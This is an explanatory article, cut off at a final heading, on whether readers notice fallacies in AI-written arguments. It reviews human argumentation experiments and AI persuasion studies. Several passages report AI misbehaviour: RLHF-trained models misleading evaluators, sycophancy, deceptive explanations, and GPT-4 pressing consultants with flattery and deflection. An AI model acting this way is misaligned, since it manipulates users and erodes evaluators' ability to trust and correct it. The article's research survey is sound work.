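# Do readers see through logical fallacies in AI-written arguments?

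## What a fallacy is and what it means to be sensitive to one

A logical fallacy is an argument whose reasons do not support its conclusion in the way they appear to. Aristotle listed thirteen kinds in the first known systematic study of the subject, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* now lists 231 names. Large language models ("models" for short), the AI systems behind chatbots, can argue for almost any conclusion, and their prose is equally fluent whether the reasons are good or bad. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether readers notice the bad reasons and whether bad reasons persuade them less.

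Suppose a town has put speed cameras on its Harbour Road, and a resident asks a model for a short argument that the cameras have reduced crashes. The model might write this:

> The cameras on Harbour Road have reduced crashes. The road averaged forty crashes a year in the three years before the town installed them, and twenty-five a year in the three years since. Traffic has not changed, and the number of crashes on similar roads without cameras has stayed level.

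Or it might write this:

> The cameras on Harbour Road have reduced crashes. The town installed them at the end of March. March had five crashes, and April had only two. The improvement began as soon as the cameras went up, so there can be no doubt that they caused it.

If every figure in both texts is true, the three-year argument gives a reader good grounds for its conclusion, but the April argument gives almost none. Monthly crash numbers on one road vary with the weather and chance, so a town that installs cameras after a bad month can expect a better month even without them.

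### Validity, soundness and form

An argument gives some statements, its premises, as evidence for another, its conclusion. Stanford University's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive arguments, whose premises are meant only to provide some grounds for it. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises.

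Neither camera argument is valid by this strict standard, because even the three-year figures could be due to luck. Most everyday arguments fail this standard too, so it is of little use for judging them. "Sound" therefore has a looser everyday sense, in which an argument's premises are true and give its conclusion real support. The three-year argument is sound in this sense, but the April argument is not.

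Both arguments have the same conclusion, though, and the flaw in the April argument does not make that conclusion false. A reader who notices the flaw has reason to disregard that argument, but not to think that the cameras failed.

Some fallacies, called formal fallacies, are errors in an argument's structure, whatever its subject. "If the cameras work, crashes will fall; crashes fell; so the cameras work" has the form "if A then B; B; so A". The same form leads from "if she's Brazilian, she speaks Portuguese" and "she speaks Portuguese" to "she's Brazilian", but she could be from Portugal. Informal fallacies depend on content, so replacing the words with letters doesn't reveal them. For these, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a working definition that doesn't mention logical form: a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is. Experiments on readers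 use mostly informal fallacies.

### The types that the experiments use

The table condenses definitions from the encyclopedias, the instructions given to participants in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), and *CoCoLoFa* (2024). *CoCoLoFa* is a collection of news comments that crowd workers, with a model's help, deliberately wrote to contain common fallacies. Names vary a little between studies. Hasty generalization is also called "faulty generalization", and the appeal to majority is also known by its Latin name, *ad populum*.

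| Type | What the arguer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalization | Draws a conclusion about many cases from very few | "Cameras cut crashes on Harbour Road, so they will cut crashes on every road." |
| False cause | Infers causation from mere sequence or coincidence | "Crashes fell after the cameras went up, so the cameras did it." |
| Ad hominem | Attacks the person instead of the person's argument | "The engineer who doubts the cameras has two speeding fines, so ignore her figures." |
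| Appeal to majority | Treats the popularity of a belief as proof of it | "Most residents think the cameras work, so they work." |
| Circular argument | Gives the conclusion, reworded, as its own reason | "The cameras make the road safer because they reduce its dangers." |
| False dilemma | Presents too few options and demands a choice | "Either the cameras stay or we accept deaths on Harbour Road." |
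| Slippery slope | Exaggerates the chance that a small step will end in disaster | "Take these cameras down and soon nobody will obey any traffic law." |
| Appeal to authority | Rests a claim on the word of someone who does not settle the matter | "A famous racing driver says the cameras work, so they work." |
| Appeal to nature | Treats what is natural as better because it is natural | "A driver's sense of danger is natural, so it beats any camera." |
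| Appeal to tradition | Treats past practice as proof of what is right | "The town always managed without cameras, so it needs none now." |

Several of these patterns resemble legitimate arguments, and definitions sometimes differ on which arguments are fallacies. *CoCoLoFa* counts it as a fallacy to insist that a claim is true because a real expert made it, if the arguer offers no other evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says most reasoning from authority is not fallacious, but that it becomes so when the authority has no special knowledge of the subject, cannot be trusted, or disagrees with other authorities. "The ministry's crash statisticians say the cameras work" is thus a fallacy under the first definition but probably a fair argument under the second.

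The strength of a slippery slope argument depends on how likely each step is. If each of three steps has an 80 percent chance of leading to the next, the chance of reaching the bottom is about 50 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is far from certain but might still be worth worrying about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Douglas Walton attaches a list of critical questions to each pattern of argument. For an appeal to expertise, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the field and whether they were speaking in a professional capacity. The pattern alone does not determine whether an argument is a fallacy. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford go further and treat the strength of any such argument as a matter of probability.

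One-line examples also make fallacies look easier to spot than they usually are. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately remarked that a fallacy that would not deceive a child when stated on its own may deceive half the world when spread through a thick book. A language model can write text that obscures a fallacy in this way within seconds.

### Bad inferences, false premises and selected facts

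The April argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises, and a careful reader can find this bad inference from the text alone. Models readily produce such inferences. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, explain why news headlines were true or false. One headline reported that the broadcaster Newsmax was planning to expand. GPT-3 wrote that this was true because Newsmax had vocally supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both of those reasons could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

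A false premise is a different fault from a fallacy. If the town's records showed forty crashes a year both before and after the cameras, the reasoning in the three-year argument would be just as good, but one of its figures would be wrong. Nothing in the text would reveal the error, so only a reader who knew the records or looked them up would catch it.

Now suppose that every statement in the model's text is true, but the text leaves out that crashes fell just as steeply on similar roads without cameras. A drop from forty crashes a year to twenty-five, sustained for three years, still looks like good evidence, but the omitted fact makes it much weaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this suppressed evidence, or cherry-picking, even when the omission is accidental. Danry and colleagues describe a similar problem when they warn that deceptive explanations can connect correct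 facts in misleading ways.

People disagree about how many of these faults count as fallacies. Under one widely accepted definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of them do, because an argument is fallacious if it is invalid or very weak, contains an unjustified premise, or ignores relevant evidence that the arguer should have known. A narrower definition is an argument whose reasons do not support its conclusion in the way they appear to. This includes bad inferences and also misleading selections of facts, since the selected facts support the conclusion less than they seem to. A plain factual error is not a fallacy in this narrower sense, because the reasons would support the conclusion if they were true.

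Some fallacious arguments are valid, so checking validity will not catch every fallacy. A circular argument is valid, since any statement follows from itself. Many false dilemmas are valid too. In "either the cameras stay or people will die; people must not die; so the cameras stay," the only obvious fault is the opening claim that there are just two possibilities.

The distinction matters for experiments because readers need different abilities to spot the different faults. A perfect logician who had never heard of the town would reject the April argument but accept both the version with the wrong figures and the one with the missing roads. If readers fall for an argument with a false conclusion, they may have reasoned badly, or they may not have known the facts.

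### Detection, convincingness and discounting

Being "sensitive" to a fallacy can also mean several things. A reader detects a fallacy by judging, when asked about an argument, that it is fallacious. In a convincingness rating, a reader reports how convincing they find the argument, often on a scale from 1 to 5. A reader discounts a fallacious argument if it changes their belief less than it would if it weren't fallacious. To measure changes in belief, a researcher can ask how likely it is that the cameras reduced crashes, show the argument, and ask again.

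Suppose some readers of the April argument all start out thinking it 50 percent likely that the cameras reduced crashes. Suppose also that the three-year argument would have moved each of them to 70 percent.

A retired statistician sees immediately that one month proves nothing, and says so when a researcher asks. But she enjoys the brisk writing, rates the argument 4 out of 5, and ends at 70 percent. She detects the flaw but doesn't adjust either number because of it.

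A driver who was recently fined for speeding finds the argument smug and rates it 1 out of 5. But he can't see an error in it, and the fall from five crashes to two stays in his mind. He ends at 70 percent too, so his low rating doesn't mean he detected the fallacy or discounted the argument.

A commuter finds no fault with the argument and also gives it 4 out of 5, but she ends at only 55 percent. She has discounted the argument without detecting the fallacy or giving a low rating. Two months of figures persuaded her less than six years would have, although she could not explain why.

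In real readers, spotting a fallacy and being unconvinced tend to go together, but not always. Chen and colleagues collected judgments on 1,000 fallacious arguments, with three people judging each. The participants chose which of five fallacies an argument contained, or "none", and separately rated how convincing it was. They gave clearly higher ratings to arguments in which they had found no fallacy. But when a model had rewritten the arguments in more emotional terms, the participants' score for identifying the fallacies was about 14.5 percent lower than for the originals, while convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations. Participants who felt enjoyment were better at identifying fallacies than those who felt fear or sadness, yet they found the arguments more convincing than participants who felt no emotion did.

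Other researchers have used people's ratings of fallacies to infer whether they detected them. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns how well justified they found fifty fallacies, along with twenty strong arguments as filler, on topics such as euthanasia and nuclear power. They treated a high rating as a failure to recognize the fallacy. They told people to be objective and to think only about the quality of the justifications, so the ratings probably reflect detection better than answers to a simple question about convincingness would. Still, a low rating may come from someone who saw the flaw or from someone who, like the fined driver, disliked the message. Dislike may explain some low ratings, since on all five topics people tended to rate a fallacy more favourably the more they agreed with its conclusion.

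Danry and colleagues measured belief instead. Their participants rated a headline or trivia statement from "definitely false" to "definitely true", read an AI system's verdict on it, with or without an explanation, and could then revise the rating. Participants did not rate the explanation itself. A change in one reader's rating cannot show whether that reader discounted a bad argument, because we don't know how far a better one would have moved them. Testing for discounting requires comparing responses to logically valid and invalid explanations that are otherwise closely matched. The two camera arguments would be a poor pair because the three-year argument contains more information and the April argument sounds cockier, and either difference could affect readers apart from the logic.

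Testing whether readers can detect fallacies also requires sound arguments for comparison. A suspicious reader who calls every argument fallacious will get a perfect score if every argument in the set is a fallacy. That reader would also call the three-year argument fallacious, but this kind of false alarm shows up only when the set includes sound arguments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all the arguments in their study were fallacious, so its yes-or-no results cannot show whether readers recognized the fallacies or were just generally distrustful.

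### Why it matters for AI

Developers train models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. If they overlook a fallacy, training does not penalize it, and if the fallacious answer reads better than the sound one, training may reward it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a related effect. After a model was trained this way, human evaluators approved more of its answers, though these were not necessarily more correct, and they accepted wrong answers as right substantially more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's mistakes, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

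The pressure varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three collections of human preferences and finds that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the widest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These studies concern wrong answers and flattery, so applying them to fallacies is an inference, and it depends on how often people miss fallacies. How often people miss them also matters for proposals to define manipulation as influence through fallacious argument.

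There are three main views on how sensitive readers are to fallacies. The first is that readers can generally tell good arguments from bad and give the bad ones less weight. The second is that readers respond mostly to things other than logic, such as fluency, emotion and agreement with what they already believe, so a fallacy makes an argument only slightly less persuasive. The third is that the label "fallacy" is itself questionable, because many arguments that textbooks list as fallacies give their conclusions real but limited support, so a reader persuaded by one may not have made a mistake.

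## The view that readers can tell good arguments from bad

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend this view with an argument about evolution. Communication lasts only if it benefits both speakers and listeners. If lies harmed listeners more than true information helped them, they would stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. A few statements prove themselves, such as "I am not mute" said aloud, but most can be made whether or not they are true. Anyone can say that the cameras on Harbour Road reduced crashes, for example. Listeners who believed everything would be so easy to deceive that they would eventually gain nothing by listening. Since people do go on listening, Mercier and Sperber infer that they must be filtering what they hear, an ability the paper calls epistemic vigilance.

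Part of this filtering concerns the speaker. Even three-year-olds show signs of trusting competent speakers more than incompetent ones. Listeners also compare the message with what they already believe. A resident who trusts the town's engineer may accept her word about the cameras, but one who doesn't will need an argument. The engineer then has to find premises he already accepts, such as the published crash figures, and show him that he can't consistently accept them and reject her conclusion. Mercier and Sperber think people evolved the ability to reason mainly for exchanges like this one, rather than to aid private thought.

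The engineer wants to win the exchange, so it makes sense for her to look for reasons on her own side. The resident wants to learn something without falling for a bad argument, so he needs to weigh her reasons properly. Mercier and Sperber use this difference to explain why people seem so much worse at producing arguments than at criticizing them. When researchers asked people to defend their opinions on topics such as the causes of school failure, most of the arguments were shallow and seldom anticipated objections. But when other researchers presented mock jurors with a verdict different from their own, nearly all the jurors could find arguments against it.

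Mercier and Sperber also point to a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10 percent of people solve such puzzles alone, but the figure reached 80 percent when people worked in groups. The transcripts suggest that most people gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, rather than simply following whoever seemed cleverest.

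The puzzle has a provable answer, though, and the people solving it could question one another. Someone reading a short text about speed cameras has neither advantage. Mercier and Sperber also expect that when everyone in a group already shares an opinion, no one examines the arguments for it, and discussion only strengthens it. So their claim is strongest for people reading an argument for something they doubt. It doesn't require them to explain what is wrong with a bad argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe humans as good at arguing but bad at thinking about argument in the abstract, which would fit the commuter who discounted the April argument without knowing why.

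### How reasonable people find fallacies

Between 1995 and 2008, the Dutch argumentation scholars Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels ran about fifty experiments on how ordinary people judge fallacies, which they describe in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009). In the first, 92 secondary-school pupils who had never studied argumentation read 48 short dialogues. In each, one speaker gave an opinion and another replied, and the pupils rated the reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

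The reply was an ad hominem attack in 36 of the dialogues. For example, one speaker says that a Ford drives better, and the other answers that the first speaker knows nothing about cars. The reply in the other 12 was just as blunt but made a relevant point, as when a scientist claims to have always done honest research and a colleague objects that the scientist has twice tampered with results. Because the set included these sound replies, general distrust alone could not produce a gap in ratings between the two kinds.

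The pupils rated the sound replies 5.29 on average and the direct insults 2.91. The fallacy penalty, which is the average rating for non-fallacious arguments minus the average for fallacious ones, was 2.38 points. Later experiments covered other fallacies, each paired with a sound counterpart.

| Fallacious move | Average rating | Sound counterpart | Fallacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of physical violence | 2.04 | 5.64 | 3.60 |
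| Appeal to majority | 2.77 | 5.88 | 3.11 |
| Appeal to ignorance (nobody has proved it, so it is false) | 2.56 | 5.56 | 3.00 |
| Ad hominem: direct insult | 2.91 | 5.29 | 2.38 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 | 2.00 |
| False analogy (the two things compared differ in a way that matters) | 3.14 | 4.74 | 1.60 |
| Ad hominem: accusation of self-interest | 3.89 | 5.29 | 1.40 |
| Ad hominem: "you do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 | 0.84 |
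| Argument from consequences (it would be unwelcome, so it is false) | 3.92 | 4.39 | 0.47 |

Van Eemeren and colleagues count any move that obstructs the fair settlement of a disagreement as a fallacy, so their list includes threats, which hardly offer reasons. But people judged appeals to majority and to ignorance nearly as harshly, and there the fault lies in the reasoning. They were poor at telling the argument from consequences from its sound counterpart, the reduction to absurdity, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something plainly false. This was partly because they didn't rate the sound version highly either. In *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (2011), van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels also report that people in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia ranked the three kinds of personal attack in the same order, and rated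 the sound replies above all three.

To check whether the pupils were only objecting to rudeness, the researchers had set a third of the first 48 dialogues at the breakfast table, a third in politics and a third in scientific debate. Pupils who cared only about manners should have been equally strict about politics and science, the two formal settings. Instead, the pupils rated personal attacks in politics (3.94) about as high as those at breakfast (4.09), but rated those in scientific debate, where the quality of an argument matters most, markedly lower (3.22). In a follow-up, 24 participants explained some of their ratings, and only 19 of the 170 explanations that the researchers could interpret concerned politeness. Another group explained their ratings of appeals to ignorance. About half of their explanations (52 of 102) showed full detection because they clearly identified the flaw,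 for instance by noting that someone who fails to convince you may still be right. Low ratings without such an explanation may reflect only a vague unease.

These tests were easy, however, because the researchers deliberately used clear-cut fallacies, mostly on topics that nobody was likely to feel strongly about. When they used contentious topics, people who agreed with an opinion rated attacks on it as less reasonable, whether or not the attacks were fallacious. In *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (2015), van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels acknowledge that in everyday life arguers try to make their fallacies look like sound moves. For example, a woman might openly threaten to harm her neighbour's barking dog, or she might disguise the threat as friendly advice to quieten the dog because he wouldn't like somebody to harm it. The researchers expected people to find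 the disguised threat less unreasonable.

The experiments also measured how reasonable people found the arguments, not how persuasive, so the low rating for appeals to majority does not show that such appeals fail to change people's minds.

### Strong and weak arguments about an exam

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. The students thought they were helping to rate its broadcast quality. Some heard eight strong arguments that relied on data, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. Others heard eight weak arguments that relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a story about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic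 post. The experimenters told half the students that the exam might begin the following year, which would mean taking it themselves, and told the other half that it might begin in ten years.

Among students who might have to take the exam, those who heard the strong arguments favoured it much more than those who heard the weak ones, by about 1.1 points on a standardized scale. Those who heard the weak arguments favoured it no more than a comparison group who had heard no recording. Among students whom the exam would never affect, the gap was only about 0.3 points, which could have been chance, and the supposed expertise of the source mattered more than the arguments did. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. On the face of it, people can weigh arguments and will do so when they have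 a reason to.

The researchers had chosen the strong and weak arguments by testing them on other people beforehand. They labelled arguments strong if they prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if they prompted mostly objections. The communication scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson objected that this makes the main result nearly circular. If an argument counts as strong because people like it when they think about it, then naturally it persuades people who think about it. O'Keefe compared the finding to a discovery that bachelors are unmarried. The experiments show that personal relevance makes people respond more to a message's content, but they don't show that people respond to its logic.

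To find out whether readers can tell good arguments from bad, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't depend on whether an argument persuades, as O'Keefe urged in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports an attempt to apply one. Two judges checked eighteen of the exam arguments against a list of critical questions, such as whether some other explanation was plausible. About 25 percent of the answers counted against the weak arguments, and only 3 percent against the strong ones. But the strong arguments also promised more attractive results. One strong argument was that the exam would raise starting salaries, while one weak argument was that it would make students more anxious. A student with no feeling for logic might still prefer the first because of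 the salaries. When the marketing researchers Charles Areni and Richard Lutz had asked people to judge logical support and attractiveness separately, people noticed only the difference in attractiveness.

The 2002 study then tested logical support on its own. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a case for an oral final exam. Every version promised the same three benefits, but half the students read versions with weaker support for each. In the strong version, for example, grades had risen by 34 percent at a university that introduced the exam. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials during the same period, which could explain the rise equally well, making this a false cause argument. Yet the weaker support made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even when they expected the exam at their own university the following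 year. Of the 302 positive and negative thoughts they wrote down, only two concerned the flaws.

Only fifteen students read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students also had to list their thoughts about the subject, not their criticisms of the reasoning, so some may have noticed a flaw without mentioning it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people check whether reasons support a conclusion whenever the subject is important to them.

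### Whether good practice also persuades

Another way around the circularity is to start with practices that people recommend on principle, and then test whether messages that follow them persuade more. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) compared such recommendations with the results of persuasion experiments. One recommendation is to state the conclusion openly, so that others can challenge it. Messages that did this persuaded more than messages that left the audience to supply the conclusion, whatever the audience's education or initial opinion. O'Keefe's other reviews also favour messages that spell out their supporting reasons and those that answer objections instead of ignoring them.

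This is better evidence than the exam experiments in one respect, because nobody chose these practices for their success in a pretest. But O'Keefe later cautioned, in *Potential Conflicts between Normatively-Responsible Advocacy and Successful Social Influence* (2007), that good conduct and persuasive success do not always go together. None of these practices guarantees sound reasoning, either. The April argument about Harbour Road has an explicit conclusion and explicit reasons, and a model could easily add a reply to an objection. A reader who values openness might be persuaded without noticing that one month's figures are almost no evidence for the conclusion.

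### What the view predicts for AI-written arguments

If this view is right, readers who see sound and fallacious versions of an AI-written argument should label the fallacious versions fallacious more often, and rarely mislabel the sound ones. They should also give less weight to the fallacious versions, a prediction Danry and colleagues tested with valid and invalid AI explanations. Both tendencies should be stronger when the subject affects readers personally or when they start out doubting the conclusion. And since good reasons are usually easier to find for true claims than for false ones, models should be more persuasive when they argue for a true answer (a truth advantage).

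AI removes one of the listener's protections. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that models do not face the social and reputational costs that discourage people from deceiving one another. They add that developers could train models to exploit weaknesses in people's epistemic vigilance. A defender of the view can accept the first point and reply that readers who cannot judge the speaker can still judge the argument. The second point is harder to answer, because most of the evidence for the view comes from arguments that nobody had optimized to fool careful readers. The view would be hard to defend if readers who cared about a subject and understood it changed their minds as much for bad reasons as for good ones.

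## The view that readers are moved by things other than logic

Checking an argument takes effort that most readers have little reason to make. A resident has to stop and think to see what is wrong with the April argument about Harbour Road. Someone who reads it on a phone at a bus stop, or who has never thought about crash statistics, may not notice the flaw but will still form an impression of whether the argument is good. According to the second view, that impression comes mostly from cues, which are features of a text that a reader can take in without following its reasoning.

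Fluency is one such cue, because readers can mistake easy-to-follow prose for a strong argument. Confidence is another. "There can be no doubt" adds no evidence to the April argument, but it sounds like something a person would write only after checking. A page with nine reasons looks better researched than a paragraph with one, and counting reasons is easier than weighing them. When an expert's name is at the top, readers can rely on the expert's judgment instead of their own, as students did in Petty and colleagues' experiment when the exam would never affect them. Readers can also compare the conclusion with their own opinion. A resident who likes the cameras has no motive to look for flaws in an argument for keeping them, but the driver with the speeding fine does.

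People who judge this way may be capable of logic, but a fallacy need not change any of the cues they rely on. A writer could put the April figures into the three-year argument and keep its tone, length, source and conclusion, and a reader who judged by those features would have no sign of the fallacy.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that people respond to the form of a reason is an experiment in a New York library, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is close to circular, since everyone who wants a copying machine has to make copies. The favour counted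 as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| What the experimenter gave | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. Langer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a script, a routine people have learned from many similar occasions. Here the script is to say yes when someone asks a favour and gives a reason, and the word "because" is enough to set it off. A large favour is enough trouble to make people listen to the reason, and then the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

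Langer and colleagues also tried this with written text. They mailed a pointless questionnaire to forty physicians and to forty people from the Manhattan telephone directory. Some cover letters were signed requests or unsigned demands, which the researchers considered normal, and the others were signed demands or unsigned requests. Physicians returned 55 percent of the questionnaires that came with a normal letter and 32 percent of the others. People from the directory returned 20 percent and 37 percent, respectively. Langer and colleagues attributed this reversal to the two groups being used to different kinds of letters.

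These are small experiments to support such a large idea. When the favour was small, fourteen of the fifteen people who heard the empty reason agreed, compared with nine of the fifteen who heard no reason, so the famous result rests on a difference of five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that this gap of 33 percentage points has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 14 points. With small and large favours combined, 37.5 percent of people agreed without a reason, 50 percent with the empty one and 62.5 percent with the real one. The empty reason therefore raised agreement by only half as much as the real one.

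A partial replication also went against the original study. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Valerie Folkes reports that people at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Two further studies failed to reproduce the original pattern, though Folkes did not use exactly the same requests. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one popular books have taken from their work.

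Letting a stranger copy five pages is also different from believing something. A person can grant a small favour without considering the reason, because thinking about it would take more effort than the favour. The experiment is better evidence that people ignore reasons when little is at stake than that they accept bad ones.

### How prior opinions affect ratings of fallacies

The evidence is stronger for one of the cues, agreement with what the reader already thinks. Marin and colleagues first asked 1,325 Finns for their opinions on legalizing cannabis, legalizing euthanasia, accepting genetically modified food, restricting immigration further and expanding nuclear power. The participants then rated ten short fallacies on each topic from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). Five argued for the proposal and five against, and each side had one ad hominem attack, one appeal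 to nature, one appeal to ignorance, one circular argument and one slippery slope. For example, the appeal to nature against nuclear power was that splitting atomic nuclei by force is unnatural.

Marin and colleagues found that participants gave fallacies on their own side an average rating of 2.63, and those on the other side 1.98. That gap is wider than the standard deviation of either set of ratings. When each side of each topic was analysed separately, after allowing for age and familiarity with argumentation, attitudes accounted for an average of 21 percent of the variation in ratings. Thinking style and scientific literacy together accounted for another 7.4 percent. Attitudes mattered more for fallacies against a proposal (28.8 percent) than for fallacies in favour of one (13.2 percent). The exception was the set of fallacies in favour of nuclear power, which even its supporters did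 not find very convincing. For those, attitudes accounted for only 3.9 percent of the variation, while thinking style and scientific literacy accounted for 16.4 percent.

The thinking measures look more important in another of the study's analyses, accounting for 21 percent of the variation in people's average rating of all fifty fallacies. The two results are compatible because each person's average covers equal numbers of arguments for and against every proposal, so most of the effect of taking sides cancels out. Attitudes mainly predict which fallacies a person will accept, while thinking style predicts how readily that person accepts fallacies in general.

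Low ratings of fallacies were most clearly associated with scientific reasoning and actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence changes. The researchers tested scientific reasoning with problems such as whether a link between larger parks and fewer endangered species proves that enlarging parks would save species. People who trusted their intuition gave fallacies somewhat higher ratings. Enjoying hard thinking did not help people reject fallacies on their own side, though people who enjoyed it rated fallacies on the other side slightly more harshly.

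Marin and colleagues found no sign that sophisticated thinkers are the most biased. Some psychologists suspect they are, because they are best at defending what they already believe. The researchers combined the useful traits into one score, and people with higher scores gave lower ratings to fallacies on their own side (a correlation of −0.39). The correlation was only −0.11 for fallacies on the other side, probably because nearly everyone rejected those anyway.

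Slippery slopes (2.67) and appeals to ignorance (2.61) were the hardest to spot, with no reliable difference between them. Circular arguments came next (2.41), then appeals to nature (2.19), and ad hominem attacks were the easiest (1.71). An insult is easy to see, whereas judging a slippery slope requires some idea of how likely each step is. Appeals to ignorance had been much less effective in van Eemeren and colleagues' experiments, where the examples were clear-cut, so the name of a fallacy is a poor guide to how many readers will miss it.

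The Finnish results only partly support the case against readers. On average, people rated even their own side's bad arguments below the midpoint of the scale. However, the participants were unusually well educated, and the researchers had told them to be objective, an instruction that people reading online discussions don't get. The study included strong arguments only as filler, so the analysis doesn't show whether agreement raised the ratings of those arguments just as much. If it did, people may favour their own side and still prefer its good arguments to its bad ones.

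### What changes when a model writes the text

People who don't understand crash statistics often write about them clumsily, which gives readers a reason to be suspicious. A model's fallacious paragraph doesn't give readers that clue. It may also look like careful reasoning, because models most often persuade with logical appeals and evidence, according to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with them. "Logical appeal" here describes a style of argument, so the April argument would count as one. On emotionally sensitive topics, the models relied less on information and more on encouragement and affirmation.

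Models can also produce far more text than a human opponent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had researched the issues, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. This was probably because the systems could supply so much information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

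This fits the view that readers treat the amount of information as a sign of quality. But readers who weighed every point would also find more information more convincing, provided it was relevant and true. The experiments show that more information persuades readers, and both views can explain why.

Volume is especially useful for answering objections. The most commonly cited example is a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues. Press accounts differ on the number of consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, while Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school, gives 72. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to check the model's output, so they are probably a subset of the 244.

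The consultants used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When consultants asked for a justification or pointed out an inconsistency, GPT-4 tended to keep its conclusion and add supporting statistics. If they persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency. After further challenges, GPT-4 used a wider mixture of claims to credibility, restated logic and friendly language. In one reply, it apologized for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had provided no financial data.

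These records show the replies the consultants received, but not how far any reply changed a consultant's mind. An experiment that BCG ran with several of the same researchers provides some evidence about results. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, reports that people who used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond its abilities did 23 percent worse than people without it. Even participants whom the experimenters had warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, partly blame the tool's persuasiveness, which makes it hard to see when a task doesn't suit it. However, trust in a usually capable tool would produce the same loss without any rhetoric.

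The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model in the consultants study is out of date and that the business case may have no correct answer. He adds that a student might also defend an analysis against a professor, and nobody would call that a trick. Models do not always defend their answers, though. In September 2026, University of Arizona News reported on a study in which seven models gave in when users pressed them with misinformed arguments. Neither behavior helps readers who judge by cues, because they get either more confident text or agreement with their own opinions.

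### Why relying on cues can be sensible

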